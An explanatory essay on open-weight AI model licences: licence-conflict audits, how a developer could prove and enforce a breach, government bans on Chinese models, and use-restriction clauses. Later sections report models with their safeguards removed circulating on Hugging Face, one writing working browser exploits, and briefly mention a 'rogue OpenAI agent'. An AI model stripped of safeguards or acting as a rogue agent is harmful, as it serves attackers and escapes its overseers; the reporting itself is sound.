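Few researchers have asked developers accused of breaking licence terms whether they agree. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced 68,778 chains from applications to models and datasets, and found a licence conflict in 52% of them. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers responsible. Eleven developers confirmed the problem, nine denied it and 40 had not answered. Eight of the eleven had already fixed it.

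About half of those who replied agreed. The rate for all the flagged chains is probably lower, because the team chose active, popular projects and problems that a developer could fix by changing or clarifying a licence statement. A developer may also accept such a report out of courtesy, without thinking that anyone broke the law.

The team's rules were also strict. They checked each licence against 23 possible terms, such as commercial use, and recorded whether it permits, forbids or requires each one. They treated any right that a licence doesn't mention as refused. MIT, unlike Apache 2.0, doesn't mention patents, so an MIT application that loads an Apache model counts as a conflict, although developers combine the two every day. More than four-fifths of the conflicts between applications and models involve only MIT, Apache 2.0 or a missing licence.

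Programs are getting better at reading licences. Wang and colleagues tested LiDetector, an earlier checker, and their own LiAgent, which uses a language model, on 124 open-source licences and 16 written for AI. They scored each with F1, which falls when a program reports wrong terms or misses right ones. LiDetector scored 76% on the open-source licences and 81% on the AI ones, while the best version of LiAgent scored 88% and 89%. But the test measures only how well a program identifies a licence's terms. It can't show whether a company has distributed the model, or how a court would read an unclear clause.

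Lawyers consider that second part the difficult one. In *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024), legal practitioners described how parties can read the same ambiguous term differently, and said that companies now sell products with far more components than anyone expected when open-source licensing began. A checker is therefore useful for finding and sorting licence files, but a person has to decide what they mean for a particular product.

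### Auditing one product

An auditor examining a single product can inspect what the company ships, which the mass scans don't do. Suppose a firm sells a help-desk program that customers install on their own servers. The program uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to search old support tickets and a merged model called NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1 to draft replies, and its installer contains the weights of both.

1. **List the models.** The auditor searches the code for commands that load a model, then checks the configuration files, the container images and the installer for weights. Each model goes on the list with its exact version, because an uploader can change a model's files and licence without changing its name.

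2. **Trace the base model.** The auditor follows the lineage on the model pages, as a modifier does before a release. The page for the merged model shows three parents. Han and colleagues traced it to 19 ancestors, among them Meta's Llama 3 and a model under the non-commercial CC BY-NC licence. If a page names no parent, the configuration file often reveals the model family. Researchers are also developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights or its answers.

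3. **Compare the label with the file.** The auditor reads the label, the licence file, the model card and the licence of every ancestor. If they disagree, the safest course is to follow the strictest until the developer answers in writing. A scanner can help to find the files, but its category for a licence isn't enough, as the "Permissive" entry for Kimi K2 showed.

4. **Establish what customers receive.** If the program downloaded the models from Hugging Face after installation, the firm would pass on no copies. Here it distributes both, so the duties to include licences and notices apply. Where a product calls another company's API, there are no weights to inspect, and the auditor has to rely on the contract and the supplier's answers.

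5. **Check the notices.** The auditor opens the installer and looks for the licence texts, copyright notices and any names that the product must display. A perfect set of files in the firm's own code repository is no use if the build process leaves them out.

6. **Record the evidence.** The record should contain the exact version of each model, a dated copy of its page and licence, a digital fingerprint of the weights files, the auditor's conclusion and any reply from the developer.

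| | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor finds | Apache 2.0 label; no full licence text when Jewitt and colleagues checked; nine training datasets without a licence | Llama 3 terms; non-commercial and share-alike terms from other ancestors |
| What the firm should do | Add the Apache text to the installer, keep any notices and note the datasets as an open risk | Replace the model before selling the program |

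The firm can fix the first model in a few minutes. Relabelling can't fix the second, because its merged weights include those of the non-commercial model. The firm could ask that model's developer for a commercial licence, but choosing another model would almost certainly be quicker.

It helps to keep the record in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX, which list the components of software and now have versions for AI models and datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found that no tool fills them in automatically, so someone has to do it by hand and check again whenever the product switches to a new model or version. The dated copies matter most if the uploader later deletes the page or changes the licence, because the firm may have no other way to show which terms came with its copy of the model.

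## Enforcing a licence and withdrawing permission

Suppose Moonshot suspects that an American cloud company with $400 million in yearly revenue is selling access to Kimi K3 under another name, without the separate agreement that K3's licence requires. Moonshot would have to prove that the model is K3 and then find a legal claim that covers this company. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a licence for model weights, so Moonshot's lawyers would have to argue from cases about ordinary software and websites.

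### Proving the breach

If the company had published its version, an engineer could compare its weights directly with K3's. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a model built on K3 stays far closer to K3 than an independently trained model would be.

A host that keeps the weights on its own servers reveals much less about which model it is running. A careful company can hide the kind of model identifier that exposed Composer 2's base, but token counts are harder to disguise. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and hosts usually report the number of tokens in each request because they charge by the token. If the counts for several hundred unusual strings all match K3's, the service is probably running a Kimi model.

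A developer can also prepare for a dispute before release by giving the model a fingerprint, which means training it to give a particular strange answer to a secret prompt. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to trace a model's origin, lists breaches of open-source licences among the main reasons to use these methods, and argues that developers who cannot trace their models have no meaningful recourse. The fingerprint has to survive later training, and a host that suspects a model has one can filter out strange answers.

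Similar behaviour doesn't prove copying, however. A model trained on K3's answers may pick up K3's habits, and K3's licence doesn't mention outputs, so the company could reply that it had only distilled K3. Moonshot would need evidence that K3's weights were on the company's machines. Once a suit is under way, an American court can order the defendant to hand over files and records, so outside tests mainly need to make the accusation plausible enough for the case to reach that stage.

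If Moonshot wants money, it also has to show how much the company used the model. This is difficult even when the host cooperates, and it was still unresolved in the Moonshot talks Reuters described. An auditor could compare the host's server logs with its invoices, but the logs may contain customers' confidential requests. If the host supplies only totals, the auditor has to trust the software that calculated them. Public figures are little help. OpenRouter publishes usage rankings, but Mozilla points out that these cover only traffic routed through OpenRouter, so they leave out a bank that buys K3 directly from its cloud provider.

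### Whether copyright protects weights

Copyright would be Moonshot's most useful claim because it binds even people who never agreed to the licence. But Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American law probably gives developers no copyright in their weights.

Their first reason is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over a work and actually formed its expression. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training, because people choose the data and the method, but an algorithm sets the value of each of the billions of weights.

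In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place the Copyright Office's refusal to register purely AI-generated works (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The case doesn't settle whether copyright protects model weights, because Thaler sought to register a picture that he said a machine had made on its own, whereas a developer can point to the work of hundreds of engineers.

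Henderson and Lemley's second reason is that American copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, however original, and weights specify how to carry out a calculation. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, also treats weights as functional, but observes that companies have used other means to keep exclusive control over what their models learn.

The best argument that copyright protects model weights is that they resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an American appeal court held that copying a program's object code infringes copyright even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from text that a programmer wrote, while weights aren't produced from any such text. They admit that the cases denying protection to functional parts of software generally involved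 copying only a part, while someone who downloads a model copies all of it.

Developers could also compare themselves to photographers, whom American courts have accepted as authors since 1884 even though the camera makes the picture. A developer selects data, writes sample answers and rates the model's replies, much as a photographer chooses the pose and the light. But unlike a photographer, who knows roughly what the picture will look like, a developer cannot foresee the weights. The comparison therefore fits a model's style of answering, which developers do plan, better than it fits the weights.

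Copyright can also protect a creative selection of material, so a developer might base a claim on its choice of training data. Henderson and Lemley are sceptical, because most developers start from huge collections of web pages and filter them automatically. They also consider whether a developer could train a model to memorise a text that the developer owns, then claim copyright in the copy inside the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives this idea some support by arguing that a work is fixed in weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them. But authors who sue AI companies make the same argument about their books, and few developers would want to strengthen those authors' case.

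Chae and colleagues also think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but they note that no precedent settles the question. The arguments against copyright look stronger, at least for weights produced by a largely automatic process. A cloud company would still take a serious risk by relying on those arguments. K3 is probably one work, so the $150,000 maximum per work is a small sum to a large host, but a court could also order the host to stop and to give up its profits from the model.

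An American developer has another reason to hesitate before suing. It must first apply to register its copyright, so the Copyright Office would have to decide whether copyright protects weights, and a refusal would encourage anyone else who wanted to ignore the licence.

### European database right and trade secrets

The European Union protects databases even if they have no creative author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover model weights, including those of a fine-tuned model, because it rewards investment. The investment is large, but a database is a collection of separate items that people can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing on its own. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting it, doesn't count, and training arguably creates the weights. Only makers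 based in Europe can hold the right, so even if a court accepted the argument, it might help Mistral but probably not Moonshot or Alibaba.

Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, so it does not cover weights that anyone can download. It could help a developer whose unreleased model leaked, or one that gave its weights only to partners who had promised to keep them confidential.

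### Conditions, contracts and copies from third parties

Open-source licences get much of their force from copyright, because a company that doesn't accept the licence and meet its conditions has no permission to copy the work. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the court allowed a copyright claim against someone who had ignored a licence's conditions, which supports this reasoning. But that case concerned ordinary program code. If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, a company can reject the licence and keep copying them.

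The developer can then rely only on contract, and whether one exists depends on how the company got the model. Someone who clicked to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama has probably made an agreement. But Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. They argue that someone who takes one of those copies has no contract with the original developer, because contracts, unlike IP rights, bind only the people who agree to them.

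The developer may still have a claim against the person who passed on the copy in breach of the agreement, but the claim is worth very little if that person is, for example, a student. Some licences require each distributor to bind the next recipient by contract. However, a recipient's promise to the distributor doesn't automatically give the developer a right to sue, and the chain of contracts ends at the first distributor who leaves the terms out.

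| Route | What the developer must show | Effect on someone who accepted the licence | Effect on someone who got a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | That weights qualify, and copying without permission | Binding | Binding |
| Contract | Agreement, breach and loss | Binding | Normally none |
| EU database right | A qualifying database with a European maker | Binding in the EU | Binding in the EU |
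| Trade secret | That the weights were still secret | Useful only before public release | Useful against someone who knew of a leak |

A later American case gives some support to contract claims. Programmers sued the makers of AI code generators that had trained on their open-source projects. According to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*, the court let the claim for breach of the open-source licences go ahead but dismissed the request for punitive damages. It did not find that anyone had broken a licence. Without punitive damages, a developer who gave a model away would struggle to recover money, because its loss would be hard to prove. Moonshot would be better placed, because it could point to the share of revenue that other hosts pay.

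The same court dismissed the programmers' claims under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright information when this would help infringement. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit also rejected an attempt to widen that section, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that welcomed the ruling. A developer whose notices had disappeared from a fine-tune might want to use section 1202, but it wouldn't help if weights have no copyright, because there would be no infringement.

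### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

US federal law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can defeat a contract claim because contracts come under state law, but federal appeal courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. Courts that follow this decision enforce most contracts.

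The Second Circuit was stricter in its 2022 ruling on the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court held that it couldn't use its terms of service to claim the control over copying that copyright law gives to copyright owners. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X Corp.'s claims against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from the social network X. He thought X was using standard terms for its many users to build a private copyright system.

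Henderson and Lemley infer that courts would treat the clauses of a model licence differently. Bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable to challenge. Naming requirements for derivative models, such as Meta's, are vulnerable in the stricter courts because they regulate copying and adaptation. Promises to pay have usually survived, even in strict courts, and the California judge said he was not concerned with an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties.

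A revenue-sharing agreement that a host has signed should therefore hold up well, whether or not copyright covers the weights. The weak point is getting hosts to sign, which they do mainly because they believe they need permission. A host could download K3 from a mirror site without clicking to accept any terms, refuse to sign and argue that nobody owns the weights. Moonshot would then have to win the copyright argument to stop it.

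Some licence terms could damage a developer's case. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), another appeal court refused to enforce the copyright in a program because its licence barred customers from making competing software for 99 years. A defendant could raise the same defence over Meta's old ban on using Llama to improve rival models.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms by December 2024. They doubt that cost is the reason, since the companies are among the largest in the world. Many of them trained their models on material from other people's websites, often against the terms of those sites. If a developer won a case against a licensee, website owners could use the ruling as a precedent against that developer.

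### Pressure outside court

Under the DMCA, a website is protected from liability for files it removes after a notice from the copyright owner. A developer can use this procedure to ask Hugging Face or GitHub to take down a copy of its model. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the files unless the developer sues within about two weeks. A developer that doesn't want a court to examine its copyright therefore has to drop the request.

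When the first Llama weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent notices about unofficial copies, but Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices. A model hub can also remove a model for breaking the hub's own rules, without deciding who owns the weights. That works well for a mislabelled fine-tune on a public page, but it doesn't affect a cloud company that has the files on its own servers.

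Moonshot has more influence over companies that want to keep working with it, such as hosts that want help with deployment or early access to the next model. A host that lost its certification would also have to explain to its largest customers why they might now need their own agreement with Moonshot.

Publicizing a suspected breach costs almost nothing and can work within days, as it did with Cursor. Recording Law describes the Cursor and Rakuten cases as a pattern of companies removing notices and presenting open-weight models as their own technology. But public accusations work only against companies with a reputation to protect, and the accuser may have to back down, as the Moonshot employees who posted about Cursor did. A private letter asking which agreement covers the model is a better first step.

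### Ending one licence or withdrawing a model

Some licences let the developer withdraw permission from a user who breaks the terms. Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta may terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The files keep working after termination, so Meta would need a court order if the user refused. Under Apache 2.0, each recipient gets permission directly from the contributors, so if a modifier breaks the licence, its customers keep their rights.

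Under the BLOOM licence, the developer reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, and users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. That right means little in practice for a downloaded model, because the developer has no connection to the machine that runs it.

Withdrawing a model from users who have complied with its licence is much harder. Apache 2.0's copyright grant is irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't address revocation, so a developer might argue that it can withdraw permission it gave for free. Users would answer that they had relied on that permission to build products, and that they had given something in return by keeping the notices. *Jacobsen* helps them because the court recognised that free licensing brings economic benefits to the licensor. The developer would also have to show that it owned rights it could withhold.

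California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden labels in the content their systems generate, and to bind licensees by contract to keep the labelling function. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A developer covered by the law can't meet the contract requirement with plain MIT or Apache terms, because they contain no such obligation. Even with a custom licence, the developer may not know who has downloaded the weights or what they have changed.

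Developers can try to tighten the rules without replacing the licence by changing a policy that it refers to. TII's licence for Falcon 180B tells users to watch the web page with its acceptable use policy for updates, so a user who has built a product on the model could find a new prohibition there. American courts often refuse to enforce changes that the other side had no notice of, but a company would rather avoid the dispute. Before downloading the weights, it should check whether the licence allows later changes, and it should keep a dated copy of the policy.

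More often, developers put new terms on the next release and leave earlier releases under their old terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion, an image generator, began with use restrictions, moved to an open-source licence and then went back to restrictions. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under an MIT licence. It later released an update of V3 under MIT as well, so the terms of a model built on V3 depend on which checkpoint its developer used. Looser terms can also help downstream developers. After the owners of the Dolma dataset replaced its restrictive licence, the developers of the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, could release them under Apache 2.0.

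Interconnected notes that K3 introduced the requirement for hosts to make a deal with Moonshot. A host that doesn't want to sign can still sell access to K2.5 if it follows the display clause, but its customers will gradually want something better. Open-weight models become outdated within months, so a developer has more leverage from being able to withhold its next model than from trying to recall its last one.

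### What a government can do

A government can forbid the use of a model even if the licence allows it, and government rules also bind people who never accepted the licence. In 2026 American officials debated whether to forbid the use of Chinese open-weight models. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described growing concern in Washington as Chinese models gained users abroad. The measures available to the US government would have very different effects.

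The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Adding Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips and technology, but wouldn't in itself stop an American firm from downloading K3. In June a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

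Sanctions are broader, because they forbid Americans from doing business with a listed company. But Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official quoted in Interconnected, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit the use of a freely downloaded model. The download might count as a transfer of information, which is exempt from sanctions. A contract with Moonshot, however, is plainly business, and it would also make it easier for the Commerce Department to use its power to block technology transactions with foreign adversaries.

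K3's revenue clause would therefore make sanctions on its developer more effective. Large American hosts could no longer lawfully sign an agreement with the developer or pay it, and the licence doesn't permit them to sell access without an agreement. Companies that run K3 internally, and hosts below the revenue threshold, might be able to continue. Sanctions on DeepSeek would have a less certain effect on hosts of V4-Pro, because its MIT licence doesn't require them to deal with DeepSeek.

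| Measure | Copies already downloaded | A large American host of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot ends a host's agreement | Other users keep theirs | Loses permission to sell access |
| Entity List | No direct effect | May continue, but faces limits on what it can send Moonshot |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Legal position disputed | Can't sign or pay |
| Ban on government purchases | Private use continues | Loses government customers for K3 |

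After K3's debut in July, Axios reported that parts of the administration were reviving earlier attempts at a de facto ban. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, covered the report and quoted experts who predicted that a ban would backfire. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, similarly argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while developers elsewhere kept using the models. It noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent.

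According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, confirmed on 15 October that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation or banned their models from the commercial market. Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose similar limits on the Defense Department for models from ten named developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax.

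The Senate text also covers derivative models, including those made by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. This is broader than most model licences, which don't cover a model's outputs. But officials would have the same difficulty as licensors in finding a hidden base model. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees found in November that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track, and one of their main recommendations was to find out which models are running. They compared the situation to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 and which later cost taxpayers billions of dollars to remove. A model is usually cheaper to replace than a radio mast, but the company has to know it is using the model.

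*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints, because the developer has already lost control of the copies. The administration's latest action, a set of new rules in November, restricts remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The rules could slow the training of the next Chinese models, but K3 would remain available. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American laboratories are also acting against tactics that Chinese developers have relied on to build their models.

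No general American ban on Chinese open-weight models appears to be in force in early December 2026. The House bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January, though members can reintroduce it. An American host that signs with Moonshot before then should make sure the contract covers what happens to its payments and its permission to sell K3 if sanctions take effect during the term.

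## Forbidding harmful uses by licence

Many AI developers try to forbid harmful uses through their licences. They list banned uses, ranging from terrorism to fake reviews, and anyone who accepts the licence agrees to avoid them. These bans are legally weak, because a court may treat them as mere promises, and people who got the model from someone other than the developer may have promised nothing. A ban can still influence someone who never expects a lawsuit, but how much depends mostly on whether that person reads licences and has something to lose.

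### What developers forbid

In 2022 the research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). The licence gives roughly the same permissions as Apache 2.0 but adds a list of forbidden uses. Users may not, for example, use the model to provide medical advice, spread false information to harm someone, or predict whether a person will commit a crime. Other developers have since used similar licences with their own lists of forbidden uses.

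The chip maker AMD's *Micro-World Open RAIL-MSD* licence covers a model together with its source code and data. Its prohibited uses include breaking the law, harassment, malware, sexual chatbots, and high-risk activities that could injure someone, such as weapons and military applications.

Like BLOOM's licence, AMD's requires anyone who distributes the model to bind the next recipient to the restrictions. AMD counts access through a website or API as distribution, so a host that never gives out the weights has the same duties, which it would not have under Apache 2.0. A distributor may add stricter terms for its customers, but it can't drop any of AMD's.

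Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* first forbids unlawful conduct, such as terrorism and the exploitation of children. It also forbids activities that are legal in most places, including military work. Users promise not to use Llama 4 for these purposes and not to "allow others to use" it for them. The second promise is hard to apply to a hosting company. A host that keeps serving a customer after learning of a fraud plainly allows it. But a host may have good privacy reasons for never reading its customers' requests, and the wording leaves open whether that counts as allowing any prohibited use.

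Some laboratories keep the list of forbidden uses separate from the licence. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), anyone who downloads or uses the laboratory's weights, modified or not, agrees to the policy by doing so. The claim that a user has agreed is weak if that user never saw the policy.

Amazon took more care over this with Ergo, which Amazon (2026) designed for software development and for agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The use policy is in the same file as the licence. As well as the usual bans on fraud and on attacking other people's systems, it has several less common terms, which Cornelißen summarises:

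- users may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards;
- anyone who uses Ergo for consequential decisions in credit, medicine, employment or law must provide human oversight, test the system and inform its end users;
- Amazon did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that Article 6 of the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk;
- Ergo is not meant for people under 18.

Only the rule on safeguards is an outright ban. The rule on consequential decisions lets users go ahead if they take precautions, and the passage on the AI Act reads more like a product description. A recruitment agency in Ohio could use Ergo to rank job applicants if a person checks the rankings and the agency tests the system and gives the required notices. An agency in Munich would have the same duties, and the AI Act also classes ranking applicants as a high-risk use. In Cornelißen's view, anyone who builds such a system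 carries the risk alone.

### How many leading models have a use policy

Most popular models have no list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues sorted the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face by licence terms. The last two rows of the table follow from their other figures.

| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence (223 of them Apache 2.0, 63 MIT) | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence with use restrictions | 89 | 17.8% |
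| Google's Gemma models, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other licences, such as "Modified MIT" | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

Only 106 of the 500 models, about one in five, had a use policy that was mentioned on the model's page. The true number with a policy is higher, because 96 of the 500 are Alibaba's Qwen models, whose pages omit the company's usage policy. Nearly a third of the permissively licensed models therefore come from a developer whose published restrictions users have little reason to know about.

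Chae and colleagues think such a policy would have little force even if users saw it, because Apache 2.0 leaves as little room for it as for OpenAI's gpt-oss policy. They propose revising Apache 2.0 for models and attaching the use policy as an exhibit.

Nobody appears to have measured whether models with use policies suffer less misuse than models without them. Chae and colleagues suggest such a comparison but say it would be hard to show what caused any difference. For instance, developers of powerful models may be more likely to write policies, and powerful models also attract more misuse. The evidence so far consists of individual cases.

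### Firms with reputations and lawyers

Meta's ban on military use appears to have restrained American defence companies. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US government agencies and contractors working on national security, and it named Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen among its partners. The contractors could have downloaded Llama long before, and Meta would probably never have found out what they did with it. But a defence contractor has to be able to show its customers that it has the right to use its software, so these companies had good reason to wait for permission.

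The ban worked in that case because the companies wanted to do something lawful that Meta had forbidden. Clauses against fraud or child abuse add much less, because both are already illegal. A bank's lawyers would advise against fraud whatever the licence said. Use clauses are most likely to change a company's behaviour in areas such as medical advice, hiring and military work, where the law leaves it some choice.

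Ergo's rule on human oversight could help an employee who wants a manager to pay for proper testing. The employee can point to a written duty, which is a better argument than general unease, though the manager may still not listen.

A company can also avoid the restrictions by choosing a different model. If Meta had refused the contractors, they could have built on a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, perhaps with some loss of quality. A ban in one developer's licence therefore mostly affects which model a company uses, unless every model good enough for the task has a similar ban.

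### Careless users

Many people break use clauses without knowing that they exist. tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, says that developers download a model as they would any other software package. The software that loads the weights doesn't check the licence, and the model "runs whether you complied or not". The blog also claims that the licence is rarely Apache 2.0 or MIT, but the count by Chae and colleagues contradicts this. Its account of developers' habits is more convincing, because the audits of GitHub found that hardly any applications built on a restricted model pass on the model's terms.

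Ordinary office work can easily break some of these clauses. AMD's policy forbids users to rely on any information from the model without first assessing it for accuracy and potential harm. Almost everyone who uses AI at work has probably skipped that check at some point, and very few would consider it a breach of contract.

A model's download page can carry safety warnings, but these are often poor. Chae and colleagues found safety information on about three-quarters of the 500 pages they examined. Much of it was general, such as a statement that the model may generate harmful content, and did not say what the developer had tested. The most popular models were no better documented than the others.

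Refusals reach careless users much more reliably than a use policy does, because they don't depend on anyone reading it. Developers train their models to turn down harmful requests, often in the same categories that the use policy restricts. Meta's training of Llama 2 covered criminal activities, hateful content and unqualified medical or legal advice, all of which its policy also restricted. Someone who asks such a model for help with a fake prescription gets a refusal whether or not they have heard of the policy.

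A developer can also make people accept the terms before they download the files, as Meta does for most Llama models on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues recommend more steps like this. The requirement reaches the engineer who downloads the model but not the people who later use the engineer's application. An engineer in a hurry may also click without reading.

### People determined to ignore the terms

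Days before Meta announced its exception for American agencies, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model for military use without Meta's approval. Their paper described the resulting tool, ChatBIT, which was built for dialogue and question answering on military subjects. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army.

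Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was investing in AI. Meta could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights and needed nothing further from it, and a suit against Chinese military institutes would have been unlikely to succeed. The researchers hadn't hidden their work, which suggests that the policy didn't worry them. Their work was presumably lawful in China and broke only Meta's rules. The report didn't establish that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

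The second case caused more direct harm. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to produce pictures of particular real people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants targeted women, from celebrities to people with small Instagram followings, and many descriptions signalled that the variants were meant for making sexual images without consent.

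The variants came from Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of image models. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had a RAIL licence that forbade users to harass others, and sexual deepfakes also broke the sites' own terms. The variants still accumulated in public for more than two years. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, which could threaten its income in a way that a licensor could not.

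Ergo's ban on bypassing safeguards had the same problem. Amazon released the model on 1 December 2026, and Cornelißen noted the next day, without giving a number, that copies with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Anyone who uses one of these copies breaks the licence.

Such copies are common for other models. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This figure does not measure criminal use, because people download these models for many reasons, including irritation with models that refuse harmless requests. It may also include several versions of the same model.

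Some of these models could nevertheless help a criminal. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

The size of the strongest models probably limits misuse more than their licences do. Cornelißen reports that the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of the latest data-centre graphics cards, depending on the type. A fraudster can't run it on a laptop, and renting the hardware means opening an account with a company that has its own terms and can close the account. But a smaller model is enough for many kinds of fraud and harassment, and the image models in the Oxford study ran on home computers.

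### The case for use clauses

Supporters of use clauses don't usually expect them to stop an army from using a model. Chae and colleagues argue that a policy can set shared standards of conduct even where nobody can enforce it in court, as professional codes do. Developers, hubs and users can cite the policy when they object to something, and a company that ignores it risks its reputation. The exception for Lockheed Martin and the others fits this account fairly well.

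A licence clause can also give a hub grounds for removing a model. Hugging Face's own content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that it was meant for any of these, and the company has struggled to decide which models break the policy. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found other altered models from the same uploader still available in November, and Hugging Face didn't explain why it had treated them differently.

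Ergo's licence forbids bypassing the safeguards for any reason, so Amazon could report every altered copy without showing that anyone planned an attack. This is the most practical argument for a use clause, because a hub employee could often confirm the breach by reading the model's page. Enforcement depends on Amazon complaining and on Hugging Face treating a breach of another company's licence as a reason to act.

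Removing a model from a hub doesn't delete existing copies, but it still hinders people with little skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. He told Stokel-Walker that offering ready-made versions to everybody is a different matter, and that Hugging Face was "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

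The third argument is that honest users can learn from a licence what the developer considers dangerous or has not tested, as they can from Ergo's licence about the high-risk uses in the AI Act. The licence also makes it harder for a company to claim afterwards that it had no warning, which may matter when a court decides who pays for the damage.

Supporters generally want better clauses as well as more of them. Chae and colleagues cite Klyman (2024), who concluded that a private company is justified in restricting conduct only if the rule is clear, predictable and proportionate and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. They call for standard templates, so that a modifier who combines two models doesn't have to reconcile two different lists. They think this would also help researchers know where the limits are.

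### The case against use clauses

The Open Source Initiative objects on principle to licences that forbid particular uses, and this objection underlies its rule on fields of endeavour. People can build freely on open-source software because they don't have to justify their purpose to every author whose work they use. If each author could forbid uses, the developer of a product with thirty components would have to obey thirty lists, written by people with different politics and ideas of harm. On this view, a society should decide through its laws what people may not do, and the law already forbids most of the conduct on the lists.

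A private company that writes the rules can also change them or make exceptions for parties it favours. Meta's policy forbade military use in general, but Meta approved American military use within days of condemning Chinese military use. There are reasonable arguments for treating the two differently, but the policy included none of them, and a company deciding whether to build on Llama could not have predicted the exception by reading it.

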